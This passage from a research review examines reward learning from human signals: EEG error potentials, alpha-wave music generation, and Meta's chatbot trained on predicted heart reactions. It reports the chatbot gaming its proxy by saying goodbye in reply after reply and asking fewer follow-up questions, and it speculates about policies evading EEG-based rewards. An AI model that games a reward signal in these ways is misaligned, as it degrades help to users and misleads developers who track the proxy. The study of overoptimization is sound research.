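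Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved that as an ensemble grows, the resulting policy approaches the one produced by the members' average reward. This is the right policy if the members' errors cancel, but if all members learn from one decoder, their average approaches the decoder's estimates of people's judgments, including its mistakes. If the decoder wrongly flags quick movements, a thousand reward models trained on its labels will learn to penalize speed. Penalizing disagreement among the models won't help, because they agree on this point.

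Ensemble members would be more useful if each learned from a different source, such as EEG, facial expressions or direct ratings. Two EEG decoders trained on different people would probably still share some errors, since surprise can produce an ErrP in anyone.

### Music trained on alpha waves

Neupane, Maharjan and colleagues, in *Brainwave Entrainment via Generative Audio Models*, ran a chain from brain signals to a music generator and then recorded people listening to the result. They wanted music that increases alpha waves, a rhythm of 8 to 13 cycles per second that accompanies relaxed wakefulness. They recorded 49 people with a one-electrode headband, first at rest with their eyes closed and then listening to music from a set of 43 tracks. A fixed formula took the place of the decoder:

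$$r = \frac{\text{alpha power with music} - \text{alpha power at rest}}{\text{alpha power at rest}}.$$

The researchers cut each track into seven-second clips, gave every clip its session's score, and trained a small reward model on pairs of clips. Its Bradley–Terry loss on validation clips fell from 0.80 to 0.56. A model that rated every pair as even would have a loss of 0.69, so the reward model had learned only a little. The researchers attribute some overfitting to the clips having only 43 distinct scores. They then trained MusicGen, a music generator from Meta, to generate music with a high predicted reward. The training objective they report has no KL penalty.

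The predicted reward rose from about −3 to 9. Pairwise training leaves the reward's zero point arbitrary, but the difference of 12 implies that the reward model assigned a probability of more than 99.999 percent to the new music beating the old. The rewards are not changes in alpha power, which cannot fall below −1 under the formula.

Alpha power in listeners' brains fell below its resting level with both versions. In the upper part of the alpha band, it fell by 5,632 units with the trained generator and 7,363 with the original. The smaller drop favored the trained generator, but the difference was far from significant ($t = 0.32$, one-tailed $p = 0.381$).

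The sample was too small to show that this is overoptimization, although it looks like it. The researchers do not report how many people took part. The values of $t$ and $p$ imply about 4 to 7 degrees of freedom, which would mean roughly three to eight recordings for each version. If the test used the upper-band figures, the difference of 1,731 units had a standard error of about 5,400. Even a trained generator that prevented any fall in alpha power would then have been only 1.4 standard errors better than the original, so the test could easily have missed a large improvement.

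The result therefore fits several explanations. The music may have improved by an amount the test could not detect, or the reward model may never have predicted alpha power in new music. The music may also have improved at first and then got worse, which would be overoptimization. The researchers saved versions of the generator throughout training, so they could play clips from each to a larger group and look for a peak. They could also test the reward model alone by taking clips from the original generator and comparing those it rated high with those it rated low.

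All of this concerns how the reward model's predictions differ from the measured signal. The study does not report asking listeners whether they felt relaxed, so it provides no evidence on how well alpha power reflects relaxation.

### Chatbots trained on predicted hearts

Meta tested the other gap on a much larger scale. Users of its chatbot can react to a message with a heart, called a Love reaction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million messages to predict which would receive one. A heart needs no decoder, but like a brain signal, it is only evidence of what a person thinks. Users give hearts to only about 0.1 percent of messages.

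Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the rate of hearts from real users. Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model, all using reward models for helpfulness and safety but with different weights on predicted hearts. They assigned users to the versions at random and collected at least a million prompts for each.

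| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users did give more hearts, so the policy did more than fool its reward model. Per million replies, the version with the highest weight earned about 280 more hearts and wrote "bye" in about 20,800 more replies, or 74 extra goodbyes for each extra heart. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages with "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to get one. The chatbot learned to close conversations, sometimes by saying goodbye in reply after reply to someone who was still typing. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

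Some of the extra hearts may reflect real pleasure. The replies became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Users who gave more hearts on their first day were also more likely to be active a week or two later, though this correlation does not show that getting more hearts from users would bring them back. However, the reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalized justified refusals.

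The fall in helpfulness is weaker evidence than the rise in hearts, because the helpfulness score came from another reward model rather than from users. Hearts were still increasing at the highest weight, so the experiment did not reach a point where optimization reduced them. But it does show that a signal can keep rising while the behavior behind it gets visibly worse. The version with the most hearts also had the most goodbyes, so a developer who tracked only hearts would have chosen it.

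They would not have seen the problem from the correlation of 0.95 either. It came from chatbots not trained to earn hearts, in which friendliness and a natural ending may have occurred together. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high. That would discourage needless goodbyes, as long as the helpfulness model gives them low scores.

### Choosing images with EEG

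The image experiment in *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* put much less optimization pressure on its decoder. The decoder only determined whether the system rewrote the prompt and tried again. Neither the image generator nor the language model learned from the EEG, and the loop stopped at the first accepted image or after a fixed number of rounds. A policy would have little chance of finding a subtle flaw in the decoder in so few attempts.

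The researchers tried the loop with seven image generators and asked people whether the final images were satisfactory, which directly tests the gap between the decoder and the person. The share of satisfactory images rose for all seven, including from 3 to 28 percent with Stable Diffusion XL and from 39 to 80 percent with Qwen-image-plus.

A rough calculation shows how much the decoder could have contributed. Suppose it is right 80.7 percent of the time about both good and bad images, as in the earlier offline test, and that each rejected image leads to a fresh random attempt rather than a better prompt. If a share $g$ of images is satisfactory, the share among accepted images is

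$$\frac{0.807\,g}{0.807\,g + 0.193\,(1-g)}.$$

For GPT-4o, where $g$ was 65 percent, this gives 89 percent, close to the observed 92 percent. For Stable Diffusion XL, it gives about 13 percent, well short of the observed 28 percent. A decoder of this quality could therefore explain most of the gain with a good generator, but better prompts must account for much of the gain with a poor one. Without a rerun on mismatched EEG, however, the results can't rule out that better prompts alone produced both gains.

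The formula also shows why selection with this decoder has a limit. The decoder accepts about one bad image in five, and each false acceptance ends the search. If it instead trained a generator over thousands of rounds, the generator could learn what the falsely accepted images had in common.

### Evoking the response without the judgment

A policy trained on old recordings can exploit errors in the models that interpret them, but it gets no information about how people would react to its new behavior. If it exploits such an error, its predicted reward rises while people's brain responses stay the same, which could explain the results of the music study. To change people's brain responses without earning their favorable judgment, a policy would need live reactions or a very accurate model of them. Meta had such a model for heart reactions, and its chatbot learned to get them by saying goodbye.

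When reward is based on ErrPs, a policy earns it by not evoking them, which it can do without behaving well. It could replace one large error with many small ones that people barely notice, or move so slowly that no single moment stands out. It could also make errors so often that people expect them, since frequent errors tend to evoke slightly smaller ErrPs. Observers who stop paying attention also produce weaker ErrPs, so a dull policy could earn more reward than an interesting one.

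Alpha waves have a similar problem in the other direction. Neupane and colleagues describe them as a sign that the brain is disengaging from outside demands. Music could cause this disengagement by calming people, but perhaps also by boring them or making them sleepy. In the driving study, the policy lost reward for situations that would provoke a strong brain response, and a car could avoid many of these situations by driving too cautiously to be useful.

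Whether a policy would find these strategies is an open question. A closed-loop stimulus study, which uses each brain response to choose the next thing a person sees or hears, could answer it. The image experiment was a study of this kind, but it ran for too few rounds to reveal the problem. A longer version could keep adjusting the images to raise the decoder's output and regularly ask people to rate them. If the output kept rising after the ratings leveled off or began to fall, the images would be evoking the response without the judgment. A second group, whose images were adjusted to raise the ratings instead, would show whether better images were still possible at that point.

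Neupane and colleagues plan a real-time version of their music system, which would suit such a test because a generator that receives live alpha readings could learn what actually raises them. Researchers could then ask listeners how they feel to find out whether the generator had learned to relax them or to put them to sleep.
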